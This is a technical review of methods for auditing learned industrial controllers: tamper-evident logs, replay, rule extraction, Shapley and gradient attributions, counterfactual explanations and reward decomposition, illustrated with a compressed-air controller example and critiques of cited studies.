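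The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of records to someone outside the plant. In *Mandato* (2026), an independent service timestamps a hash of each batch of records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes its hashes on a blockchain, mainly for disputes between parties with no intermediary they both trust. A plant already has a regulator and could email the hash there. One 32-byte hash a day comes to about 12 kB a year.

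The plant can alter a log entry undetected until it sends the next hash. If it sends one at midnight, it has six hours to alter the record of an incident at 18:00. With hourly hashes, it has at most one hour.

An operator may want to show a regulator one record without disclosing a whole day of production data. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a Merkle tree for this. Software hashes each record, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which the plant deposits. For a day of 17,280 records, the operator can prove that a record belongs to the set by supplying 15 other hashes, or 480 bytes.

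In tests on artificial workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system for software agents detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without false alarms. But it doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, or that new entries are trustworthy once an attacker controls the computer that writes them.

### Replay and why it can fail

An unaltered log can still contain an action that the policy never chose. To rule this out, an auditor loads the stored policy, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

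You et al. replayed 96,350 commands and reproduced every one with zero error. Their audit program starts from the recorded observation, the phase, the stored network and the settings, then computes each stage from its own result for the previous stage. It uses the stored intermediate values only for comparison. If it took the stored proposal as an input, the final command could match even if the network had never produced that proposal.

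Another test was to switch off one rule at a time. In 1,996 pairs of calculations where the rule had been altering the command, removing it moved the command in the direction specified beforehand. In 3,139 cases where the rule should have made no difference, the command stayed the same. An auditor can run the same test on record 12,961 by replaying it without the limit. The command rises from 0.60 to 1.00, which confirms that the limit had reduced it.

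Exact agreement is easier in a simulation than in a plant, where rounding can make a replay differ from the log even when nobody has altered it. Suppose the forecast was 0.97 and the averaged pressure was 7.9004 bar, which the log stored as 7.90. The policy set full load because the pressure was just above 7.9, but the replay uses exactly 7.90 and gives a load of 0.288. In ordinary states the same rounding changes the load by only 0.0004, so a large mismatch after a tiny rounding error is worth investigating. It means the policy's output jumps at that point. The log should store inputs at the precision the policy received.

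Hardware can also change the result, because computers round after each addition and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order. A machine that keeps four digits would get 1000 if it added 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, but 1001 if it added the two small numbers first. Liu did not test replay across different hardware. Mahale, writing about systems built on language models, attributes the limit on exact replay to serving software whose results can depend on what else the computer processes in the same batch. A server that ran the policies for several compressors in one batch could have the same problem.

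Recurrent networks, such as the one Bezold and colleagues trained, carry a memory from one step to the next, so the same pressure and forecast can produce different loads at different times. To replay an action from the middle of the day, an auditor therefore needs more than the inputs and output logged for that step. Either the recorder has to store the memory as well, or the auditor has to replay everything since the last reset. A memory of 64 numbers at four bytes each would add 256 bytes to every record and more than double the log. Storing the memory once an hour would take less space, and the auditor could replay from the last stored copy before the action.

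Some policies choose actions partly at random, particularly during training. Replaying those choices requires a log of either the random numbers themselves or the generator's seed and position. This record also helps with causal analysis after an incident. The simplest solution for a plant is to run the policy without randomness.

The auditor and the operator should agree on a tolerance before the replay, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that every record passes. A tolerance of 0.001 would allow small differences between processors but not the jump from 0.288 to 1.

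### Six separate tests of auditability

A policy can pass these checks without anyone understanding it. Liu's single-author preprint from September 2026 treats auditability as six properties and tests each separately. The experiments use two standard toy problems: CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing upwards. Liu trained eight networks on each problem from different random starting points.

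Liu then extracted rules from the training logs. A program divided each measurement into four bands, which gave 256 possible combinations for CartPole and 4,096 for Acrobot. A combination became a rule if the network had taken the same action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of cases. Liu also merged the rules of all eight networks into one policy.

| Property | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
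| Trace integrity | Hash chains, and recorded actions rerun in the simulator | All checks passed |
| Lossless coding | Exact recovery of compressed logs | Passed, but the files were 8–10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | Share of new steps to which a combined rule applied | 98.3% on CartPole, 95.7% on Acrobot |
| Behavioural agreement | Same action by two networks in fresh states | 51.4% on CartPole; not tested on Acrobot |
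| Composition quality | Score of the combined rules | 206 out of 500 on CartPole, where four of the original networks scored 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Checks on estimates of future reward | Failed on both problems |

On CartPole, an average of 56% of the distinct rules in a pair of networks' rule sets appeared in both sets. On Acrobot, the average was only 9.6%. Liu measured behavioural agreement for only one CartPole pair, whose overlap was 58%. The two rule sets shared 77 conditions and recommended the same action for each. But the networks chose the same action in just 51.4% of 10,000 new states, and guessing between CartPole's two actions would give about 50% agreement.

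Liu offers two possible explanations. One is that each measurement has only four bands, so two networks can share a rule and still act differently at many points within the same band. The other is that the networks behaved very differently in states from each other's runs. In 5,000 states from the second network's runs, the first chose one action 4,994 times, while the second split its choices almost evenly. A third possibility is that the rules describe the training period, when the networks were still changing and chose their actions partly at random.

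One pair of networks on a toy problem is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a plant, but it shows that two networks can behave very differently even when the log is valid and their rules look similar. A developer who retrains the example controller and finds most of the extracted rules unchanged still has to compare the old and new policies directly, especially above 7.9 bar and 0.95.

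For the first row of the table, Liu also did a different kind of replay, rerunning the recorded actions in the simulator and checking that the same states and rewards followed. This confirms the record of the environment but not that the network chose those actions. A plant can't be rerun this way, because nobody can recreate yesterday's demand and leaks exactly.

### Decision records that include reasons

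Some designers want the log to contain reasons as well as actions. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes TRACE, a framework in which a robot records the objects it detected, the sensor evidence for them, its estimate of the situation, the action it chose, the alternatives, and the conditions under which it would have acted differently. In one example, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away and records that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away.

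Temel tested the framework on 500 decisions by a simulated warehouse robot. Evidence traceability, the share of decision factors with a documented link to a sensor reading, was 98.6%. Temporal continuity, the share of time without gaps in the log, was 99.0%. Decision reconstructability, the share of records that contain an action, alternatives and a rationale (true or not), was 98.1%. That figure is inconsistent with Temel's statement that 23 of the 500 records fell short, which would give 95.4%. The simulation introduced lost links and cut-off rationales at rates Temel had chosen, so the scores partly reflect those rates. Temel estimated the scores of the competing explanation methods without running them.

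Temel claims that TRACE satisfies Article 12 of the AI Act because it keeps a complete, immutable record of every decision. But five of the 500 records were missing, and the paper describes no hash chain, signature or other mechanism that would prevent changes. The European Commission's text of Article 12 doesn't require records to be immutable or to include alternatives or rationales. TRACE might well meet the article's requirements, but a much simpler log might too.

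The claims about Articles 13 and 14, which concern interpreting and overseeing the system, are weaker because they depend on people understanding the records. Temel acknowledges that no investigators have tried using them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy part of the recording duty without supporting human oversight. Temel also claims compliance with ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, on the basis of a warehouse simulation. The standard requires a risk assessment, which a decision log could inform but not replace.

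TRACE would be difficult to apply to a learned plant controller. The robot in TRACE compares several possible actions, so the alternatives in its record are ones it actually compared. The example controller takes two inputs and outputs one load, without comparing alternatives. Another program would have to fill in the alternatives and the rationale, and the log would then contain a post hoc explanation that looks like a recorded fact. Outside reviewers would not need the model's weights, which Temel presents as an advantage, but without the weights they couldn't replay the decision to check that explanation.

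The records are also large. At ten decisions a second and 2–5 kB each, one robot produces 1.7–4.2 GB a day, at least 500 times as much as the compressor log. Temel therefore suggests keeping all full records for 24 hours, then replacing those of routine, unflagged decisions with summaries. But auditors can't replay a summary, and decisions affected by a defect that nobody has noticed yet are likely to be among those summarized.

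### What a perfect log leaves open

Suppose the example controller's log is complete, its hashes match those the regulator received, and every action replays exactly. The auditor then knows which policy ran, what inputs it had, what it proposed and what command the compressor received. If the log shows that the policy proposed full load at 7.93 bar with a forecast of 0.97, that single record proves that the policy behaves this way.

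All of the roughly 6.3 million records in a year's log can replay correctly even if the policy is faulty, as long as none of them covers the conditions where the fault occurs. The log also gives no reason for an action beyond the inputs and the weights. If the pressure sensor reads 0.1 bar too low, the log records the wrong pressure.

A dishonest recorder can pass every check. It could write that the tank was at 7.70 bar, the forecast was 0.80 and the policy chose a load of 0.42, when the compressor actually ran at full load. The policy does produce 0.42 from those inputs, so the replay succeeds, and the hash chain protects the false record as well as it would a true one. Liu also says that hashes and replay cannot establish whether the recorder is honest.

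An auditor needs a measurement that the recorder doesn't control. A 30 kW compressor uses 0.5 kWh a minute at full load, and would use about 0.2 kWh at a load of 0.42 if its power were proportional to its load. A separate electricity meter would therefore show if the record gave one of these loads while the compressor ran at the other, provided the meter's readings were stored where the controller's software couldn't change them.

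## Attributing an action to the controller's inputs

A log can prove that the example controller set full load when the tank was nearly full, but it doesn't record why. Feature attribution is meant to explain the action by scoring each input's contribution to it. Bezold and colleagues applied two such methods, gradient sensitivity and Shapley attribution, to their compressed-air controller, and described the policy as operationally safe partly because of the results. Whether attributions can support that conclusion depends on what the scores measure.

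### Gradient sensitivity

For a policy π and an input j, the sensitivity in a state s is

g_j(s) = |∂π(s)/∂s_j|

which is the size of the action's response to a very small change in that input. The software that trains neural networks can also compute this derivative. Averaging over N states gives one score per input:

G_j = [g_j(s₁) + g_j(s₂) + … + g_j(s_N)] / N

In an ordinary state of the example controller, the sensitivity is 1 per bar for pressure and 0.4 for the demand forecast. This ranking depends on the units. If pressure were measured in kilopascals, its sensitivity would be 0.01 and the forecast would rank first. Analysts therefore normally rescale the inputs before comparing them.

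The absolute value also removes the direction of the effect. A controller that ran the compressor harder as the tank filled would get the same score of 1 for pressure as one that eased off.

At 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, the policy sets full load only because both inputs are high. It also sets full load in every state nearby, so both sensitivities are zero, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that neither input matters there.

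Averaging the sensitivities hides the defect almost completely. For pressures from 7 to 8 bar and forecasts from 0 to 1, the load is cut off at 0 or 1 in a tenth of all states, where the sensitivity is zero. The average sensitivity to pressure is therefore 0.9 without the defect and 0.895 with it. Estimating this average from a random sample of 800 states gives a standard error of about 0.01, twice the difference. A real network's output would rise steeply at the edge of the faulty corner instead of jumping, and a state sampled on that slope would have a very large gradient. But the slope may be so narrow that no sampled state falls on it.

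### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution starts from a baseline, here 7.5 bar and a forecast of 0.5, where the example controller's policy sets half load. To explain the action at 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, an analyst runs the policy on every combination of baseline and actual input values.

| Inputs at their actual values | Pressure | Forecast | Load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
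| Pressure only | 7.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Forecast only | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Both | 7.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The contribution of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, C runs over all sets of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in such a set, and v(C) is the load when only the inputs in C have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each change counts for half:

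pressure: ½ [(0.05 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 0.7)] = −0.075

forecast: ½ [(0.7 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 0.05)] = +0.575

The two numbers add up to 0.5, the difference between full load and the baseline's half load. The action is dangerous because the compressor is at full load with the tank 0.05 bar below its limit. Yet the numbers look sensible, since high pressure reduced the load a little and high expected demand raised it a lot, as an engineer would hope.

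Without the defect, the policy would have set a load of 0.25, with contributions of −0.45 from pressure and +0.2 from the forecast. The contributions have the same signs for this safe action as for the dangerous one. The two actions differ most in the load itself, which the log already contains.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out four conditions that only this division of credit satisfies. The contributions must add up to the total change. An input that never changes the output gets zero, and two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same amount. If two policies are mixed in some proportion, their contributions mix in the same proportion.

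These conditions explain why the defect is hard to see in the attribution. It adds 0.75 to the load only when both inputs are high, so the formula gives 0.375 to each. Pressure's attribution changes from −0.45 to −0.075, and the forecast's from +0.2 to +0.575. The defect is easier to see in the table of loads. With the forecast at 1.0, raising the pressure from 7.5 to 7.95 bar increases the load from 0.7 to 1.0, which no sensible controller would do. An auditor should therefore ask for the loads as well as the attribution.

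### Choosing the baseline

The action stays the same whatever the baseline, but its explanation can change completely.

| Baseline pressure and forecast | Load at the baseline | Pressure's contribution | Forecast's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 bar, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.075 | +0.575 |
| 7.95 bar, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 7.5 bar, 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 7.89 bar, 0.94 | 0.286 | +0.315 | +0.399 |

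The last two baselines expose the defect because they show high pressure increasing the load. An investigator would probably ask what changed when the compressor went to full load, and the last baseline, which lies just outside the faulty corner, shows this. The first shows why the load differs from that of a normal day, which is a vaguer question.

Analysts often use a set of background states instead of a single baseline, and average the load over the whole set for each combination of inputs. The developer's choice of background states still influences the signs of the Shapley values, though this is harder to spot. An auditor cannot check a report that gives Shapley values without the baseline.

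### Independent or correlated inputs

Using a set of background states requires deciding which values may replace an unknown input. Suppose the plant's records contain only two equally common states: 7.5 bar with a forecast of 0.5, and 7.95 bar with a forecast of 1.0. Pressure is higher in the second state because the plant always builds it up before a peak.

If the analyst treats the inputs as independent, a known pressure of 7.95 bar can occur with either forecast, and the average load is (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525. If the analyst accounts for the correlation, 7.95 bar occurs only with a forecast of 1.0, and the load is 1. The formula gives −0.0375 for pressure and +0.2875 for the forecast under the first approach, and +0.125 for each under the second. The attribution to pressure changes sign even though the policy, the action and the records are the same.

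Both approaches have a weakness. The independent, or marginal, version runs the policy on combinations of inputs that never occur in the records, such as 7.95 bar with a forecast of 0.5. The correlated, or conditional, version can credit an input that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are correlated, the second still gets some of the credit, because knowing it helps to predict the first. The independent version is probably better for an auditor who wants to know how the controller would respond to a faulty sensor, because a fault breaks the usual correlations.

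Many early studies assumed that the controller's inputs were independent, without discussing the assumption. They used SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) reports that SHAP offered only approximations that make this assumption.

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared KernelSHAP with an alternative, causal SHAP, on a real robot arm. KernelSHAP assumes that inputs are independent, while causal SHAP also counts an input's indirect effects through other inputs. To use causal SHAP, the analyst has to specify which inputs influence which. The policy's eight inputs were the arm's joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distance to a lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. Its four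 actions moved three joints and opened or closed the gripper.

KernelSHAP and causal SHAP explained the same actions differently. KernelSHAP gave more credit to the distances, which accounted for over half of the total in three of the four actions while the arm was pulling the lever. Causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which determine those distances. When the gripper closed on the lever, KernelSHAP ranked the lever's current angle as the most important input, while causal SHAP ranked it lowest overall. Remman and colleagues found the low ranking curious because gripping the lever requires knowing where it is.

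The software also forced some errors in the causal ordering. It required a place in the order for the desired angle, which influences no other input, and it made the joint angles influence the gripper opening. Remman and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by whether they agreed with human intuition, so their study showed that the choice of method matters but not which method was right. In a compressed-air plant, causal SHAP would presumably move credit from the tank pressure to the compressor loads that produced it.

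### Several actions, and the states to explain

A controller for several compressors has several outputs, and an analyst can explain each one or their sum. Bezold and colleagues explained the sum. Suppose high pressure lowers one compressor's setpoint by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.3. Pressure then contributes nothing to the sum, although it shifted 30% of a compressor's capacity from one machine to the other. The sum can also make a large physical change look small. Their fixed-speed compressor appears to switch at a setpoint of about 50%, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would start a 30 kW machine while adding only 0.02 to the total. An auditor can reasonably ask for the separate contributions, since they must be calculated before they can be summed.

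The background states can come from a random generator or from real operation. Random generation can produce unusual combinations, but many may be physically impossible. Recorded states are realistic but mostly ordinary. Remman and colleagues ran 15 test episodes on the real arm, selected three events to explain, and used the remaining episodes as background.

de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded states from a simulated Cessna Citation. Its controller kept learning during flight, while SHAP assumes fixed weights. They therefore chose stretches of flight in which the weights changed by less than 10%, and took 200 background samples from each.

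Plotting each input's contribution against its value produced nearly straight lines, which were interpreted as control laws. For the example controller with the first baseline, the same plot would show a line falling by 0.1 for every 0.1 bar of pressure, and the engineer would recover the controller's pressure gain from the slope. States in the faulty corner would lie well above that line.

In the last 25 seconds of one manoeuvre, the aircraft's controller became unstable and the elevator began to chatter. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen left this part out of their explanation because the weights were no longer steady. This was correct for the method, but the explanation covered only the good behaviour, and an accident investigator would need the failure explained.

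### The compressed-air study

Bezold and colleagues' simulated tool factory has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors. They trained policies to control all three and one policy to control a single compressor. The inputs were the tank pressure, the current load of each compressor and, depending on the policy, one, three or five forecast values at five-second intervals, so the longest forecast covered only 25 seconds.

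One study of a policy for controlling compressors began with a simple test that needs no attribution method. The researchers held the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar, raised the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and plotted the policy's output. The output rose smoothly with one compressor but in jumps with three. They interpreted the jumps as the policy bringing in additional compressors.

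This test would reveal the defect in the example controller. At 8.0 bar, the load would climb to 0.18 as the forecast approached 0.95, then jump to 1. The curve at 7.9 bar would not show the jump, because the faulty corner starts just above that pressure. Someone would also have to recognise the jump as a fault, and with three compressors it might look like one of them switching on.

Bezold and colleagues generated 800 random states for the gradients and, for SHAP, 1,024 random background states and 120 random states to explain. Pressure had the greatest influence in every configuration, and the first forecast value usually came second. Low pressure and a high forecast increased the output, and high pressure reduced it.

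The methods disagreed in the configuration with three compressors and three forecast values. SHAP ranked the load of the first compressor above the first forecast value, and the gradients ranked them in the reverse order. Bezold and colleagues regard the overall agreement as robust evidence that pressure and forecast govern the policy. They suggest that interactions between inputs probably explain why compressor loads rivalled some forecast values in importance in the more complex configurations, but they don't say why the two methods disagreed. The methods may have disagreed because a gradient measures only the response to a tiny change, so an input that triggers a step change in the output can have a large Shapley value and a gradient near zero.

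Both methods also examine the same network, so their agreement is evidence about which inputs it uses, but not independent evidence that it uses them safely. Pressure has the higher average sensitivity in the example controller as well, with or without the defect.

The network also has a memory, but the states used for the attributions contain only pressure, forecasts and loads. The attributions therefore assign no share of the action to what happened earlier.

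The study also explained nine selected cases that combined minimum, normal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%. This is a good choice because it includes the combination of high pressure and high demand, which a random sample of 120 states could miss. At maximum pressure, the pressure's contribution was strongly negative, which Bezold and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had learned the plant's limits.

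For the example controller at 8 bar and a forecast of 1.0, the same analysis gives −0.1 for pressure and +0.6 for the forecast. The value for pressure again has the reassuring negative sign, and the load is again 1. The useful evidence here is the output, which a developer could get by running the policy once.

When Bezold and colleagues varied the pressure over time at constant demand, its contribution stayed positive, even though high pressure had negative contributions elsewhere in the study. This could happen if all the pressures in the sweep were below the typical pressure of the background states. Bezold and colleagues describe the behaviour as physically plausible but do not discuss why it differs from their other results.

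Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a policy trained for only five iterations. The first compressor's load was the most influential input, ahead of pressure and forecast. They conclude that explanations are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well.

That conclusion is a problem for an auditor because the strange ranking may have accurately described a bad policy, and a regulator needs explanations that can reveal bad policies. If a developer dismisses implausible attributions as noise and accepts plausible ones as confirmation, the method can never provide evidence against the controller. The experiment suggests that SHAP can distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one, but showing that it can detect a small fault in a finished policy would require a separate test.

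### What the study tested and what it concluded

Bezold and colleagues call the policy "physically plausible, operationally safe, and energetically reasonable", and suitable for deployment in industrial control. Their evidence that it performs well comes from the one simulated day mentioned earlier, when it saved about 4% of the energy. Varying the reward weights changed the balance between energy, pressure and switching but not the general strategy.

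The forecasts appear to have been the demand values that actually followed, since the paper describes them as future consumption and leaves forecast uncertainty to later work. If so, the policy never received a wrong forecast, and a defect like the example controller's could have gone unnoticed. The paper also reports no tests with a faulty sensor, a leak or a compressor that fails to follow its setpoint.

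The attributions can't fill these gaps because they describe how the policy responds to its inputs, not what the plant does next. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion, that the policy responded to pressure and demand in the expected direction in the sampled states and stayed within the limit on one simulated day. Bezold and colleagues come close to this in their introduction, where they call for more research on rare and adversarial situations before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical systems.

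### Attributing a return or a prediction

In ordinary machine learning, Shapley values explain a model's prediction. Several aspects of a reinforcement-learning controller can be explained, and SVERL, a 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues, separates three of them.

| What the values explain | What the analyst calculates with some inputs hidden | Question about the example controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
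| Behaviour | The policy's average action in the states it visits that match the known inputs | Why did it set full load? |
| Outcome | The return when the policy has to act without the hidden inputs | Which inputs help it to run the plant well? |
| Prediction | The average predicted return in the matching states | Why did the value function expect a good result? |

An input's contribution to an action can differ sharply from its contribution to the outcome. In a road example from the 2023 paper, a vehicle turns left because of a sign at a junction where both routes to its destination are equally short. The sign gets a large share of the credit for the turn but none for the length of the journey.

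Applying Shapley values to a value function can also give credit to an input that affects neither the program's behaviour nor its performance. In another example, a program moves through a small grid and always goes north. Each move adds −1 to the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row. With no coordinates known, the average prediction is 8.5. Knowing that the program is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the program would go north and get a return of 8 from that row with or without the coordinate as an input.

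An input can also determine the action yet contribute nothing to the predicted return. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is always zero. Every square therefore gets a contribution of zero, including the two that force the program to block.

The distinction matters in emergency control of power grids, where a controller has to act quickly after a disturbance, for instance by disconnecting some customers to prevent a wider blackout. Zhang and colleagues published two studies of explanations for such controllers, in 2020 and 2021. Beechey and colleagues report that both applied SHAP to the value function. A grid operator could use the results to see which measurements made the predicted outcome better or worse, but not to learn why the controller disconnected one area and spared another.

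For a plant, a prediction also reflects any mistakes made in training. If the example controller's simulator always had accurate forecasts, its value function would probably predict a good return in the faulty corner, and an attribution would then divide up a wrong estimate.

Explaining the outcome comes closer to answering a safety question, and it can show that an input is harmful. In a simulated taxi task, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger reduced the return because it made the program more likely to drive to the destination first. A wrong forecast could have a similar effect on the example controller.

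One version of the method hides inputs only in the state under examination, which changes very little in a plant whose controller acts every five seconds. If the example controller lost its forecast for one step and used 0.5 instead, the load would drop to 0.05 but return to full load five seconds later. Another version hides the inputs in every state, which would keep the load low throughout the peak and reveal the forecast's part in the overpressure. Both versions require running the plant or a simulator with inputs missing. Nobody would do this in a live plant near its pressure limit, so the explanation depends on the simulator's accuracy.

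### Approximating Shapley values for larger controllers

The number of input combinations doubles with each additional input. Bezold and colleagues' largest configuration has nine inputs, which give 512 combinations. With 1,024 background states, an exact calculation takes about half a million runs of a small network for each explained state, which an ordinary computer can manage. With 36 inputs, there are about 69 billion combinations.

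In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network learns to predict what the policy would do with some inputs hidden. Several states may look the same without those inputs, so the network's best prediction is the average action across them, which is the quantity used in the Shapley formula. A second network learns to predict each input's contribution, and a final correction makes the contributions add up to the right total.

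FastSVERL was tested on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states and eight inputs, where exact values are available. Its mean squared errors, averaged over 20 runs, fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1. In the example controller, a deviation of that size could turn pressure's value of −0.075 positive.

In a larger version of the game with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about 1.2 million updates of the first network and 0.7 million of the second, similar to the figures with 24 inputs. But nobody can calculate the exact values for a game that large, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training error doesn't show that the explanations are accurate.

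They also found a faster method that replaces the first network with single sampled states. In the small game, it halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact values.

A plant could not yet rely on this method, for several reasons. The experiments used discrete actions, such as choosing a letter, while a compressor load is continuous. The theory extends to continuous actions, but continuous states make it harder to estimate how often the policy visits each state. That matters for rare faults, because the proofs of accuracy apply only to states the policy visits. Beechey and Şimşek also did not test the method with users, so it is unclear whether engineers would understand the results.

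Retraining the policy adds another source of error. When the explanation networks were trained alongside a policy that was still learning, errors rose sharply as the policy changed if the networks received only one or two updates per policy update. With ten or fifty updates, errors stayed fairly low. A plant that installed a new policy but kept the old explanation network would receive attributions for a controller that no longer runs, so its log should record the version of both.

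## Explaining an action by alternatives and tracing an incident to its cause

Feature attribution divides the credit for an action among the controller's inputs. After an overpressure, an investigator is more likely to ask about alternatives. Would the example controller have chosen a lower load if the pressure or the forecast had been slightly different? How much more reward would full load earn than a quarter load? Which earlier commands would have had to change for the tank to stay below 8 bar? The investigator can answer the first question with the policy alone. The other two also require estimates of future reward or a simulator, and errors in these carry over into the answers.

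### Which inputs would have changed the action

*STACHE* (2025) defines a minimal counterfactual state as the state closest to the actual one in which the policy acts differently:

s* = argmin d(s′, s₀), over all states s′ with π(s′) ≠ π(s₀)

Here s₀ is the actual state, π is the policy and d is the distance between two states. The method also maps the region around s₀ where the action stays the same, which shows how stable the decision is.

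A compressor's load is continuous, so in an ordinary state even a pressure change of 0.001 bar alters the load slightly and satisfies the definition. The investigator therefore has to say how large a difference in load counts, for example 0.2 or more.

At 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, the example controller sets full load (1.00). If only the pressure is lowered, to 7.90 bar, it sets a load of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.30. The controller therefore reduces the load when the tank has more room for air, the reverse of what the physics requires. This comparison exposes the defect, although the Shapley values for the same state looked sensible.

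The search may instead return a forecast of 0.95, which reduces the load to 0.23. A lower load for lower demand seems reasonable. If pressure is scaled from 7 to 8 bar and the forecast from 0 to 1, the pressure change and the forecast change each cover 5% of the range, so a program that returns one answer could return either. At 7.93 bar and 0.97, the forecast is closer to the edge of the faulty corner than the pressure is, so the program would return only the forecast change, which looks harmless. An auditor should ask for the nearest change in each input separately.

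A nearby state is a poor explanation if the plant could never reach it, so *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) adds requirements for controllers that take a sequence of actions. The alternative state must be realistic, recent and reachable through the controller's actions, and it must arise with reasonable certainty despite random disturbances. The state at 7.90 bar easily meets these requirements, because a tank that gains 0.2% every five seconds was at that pressure about 15 seconds earlier.

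*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes software that searches for states where the policy acts differently. One method, RACCER-Rewind, goes back to an earlier state in a simulator and tries other sequences of actions from there. Another, RACCER-Advance, searches forwards from the present state. Both prefer sequences that are short, likely under the policy and reliable under random conditions. An evolutionary algorithm combines and varies 100 candidate sequences over 24 generations.

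The researchers tested the software on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 inputs. For 100 selected states, every method found a counterfactual 99% of the time. A neural network that generated states directly took more than half a day to train and then less than a millisecond per state, but only 82% of its states were physically possible. The rest broke limits such as a station's capacity for bikes. The simulator searches produced only possible states, but each state took about 35 seconds with Advance and 71 with Rewind. Both searches are fast enough for an audit but too slow for an operator with twenty seconds to act. The researchers also had to modify the simulator so that it could restart from any past state, which a plant's simulator may not allow.

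Requiring realistic states can also exclude some that matter for safety. A stuck sensor might report 7.2 bar while the tank is at 7.95, a combination that never occurs in a normal run. An auditor who has the policy should test it on those inputs, which doesn't require a simulator.

Someone still has to ask about the right state or action. At 7.7 bar and a forecast of 0.8, the load is an unremarkable 0.42. If the auditor asks for the nearest state with full load, the correct answer is in the faulty corner, just over 0.2 bar and 0.15 of forecast away. Under the ordinary formula, the pressure would have to fall to 7.12 bar at the same forecast to produce full load. A search that follows the policy's slope would miss the corner, because the load near 7.7 bar rises as the pressure falls, so the search would move toward lower pressure. Checking every 0.05 bar and every 0.05 of forecast takes only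 441 runs of the policy, and two of them land in the corner.

### What an action would gain over its alternative

To compare full load with a quarter load, an analyst can split the expected return into the parts of the reward function. If the reward is a sum of components c, the value of an action splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The difference between two actions' estimates then shows which components favour each action. Suppose the developer has such estimates for the example controller, in units of cost, at 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0. These numbers are invented.

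| Part of the expected return | Full load | Quarter load | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy cost | −4.0 | −5.5 | +1.5 |
| Pressure penalty | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −4.2 | −5.6 | +1.4 |

According to these estimates, filling the tank now saves 1.5 in electricity during the peak, when the tariff is higher, but adds 0.1 in pressure penalties, so full load is better by 1.4.

The table shows the trade-off much more clearly than an attribution to inputs does. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies in which reward decomposition was more useful than summaries of behaviour for identifying an agent's priorities. Those priorities follow the weights in the reward because, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes, a learning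 program maximises the reward exactly as written. A regulator who sees a pressure difference of only 0.1 should therefore ask whether the risk is small or whether the reward just assigns it a small penalty.

The estimates usually come from the critic, the network that learns the value function during training, so the table repeats the critic's errors. Suppose the simulator's forecasts were always right, but the plant's are too high one time in ten, and each such error adds 20 in pressure penalties at full load. The pressure term for full load is then −2.2 instead of −0.2, and the total is −6.2. If the quarter load's total stays at −5.6, quarter load was the better choice. The decomposition then shows why training favoured full load, but it doesn't justify the action. Liu's checks of value estimates, which failed on both toy problems, suggest that such errors are not unusual.

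The critic's ratings can also conflict with the policy's choice, since in many designs the policy chooses actions without using those ratings. If the critic rates a quarter load higher than the full load the policy chose, training has left an inconsistency that the developer should investigate.

Kim and colleagues simulate what happens after each action and add up each reward component over time, so they don't need the critic. A language model first rewrites the reward function to return each component separately. In their four-tank process, the components are the errors in two water levels and a small penalty for abrupt changes in pump voltage. The method requires no retraining and shows when each error or penalty is likely to occur.

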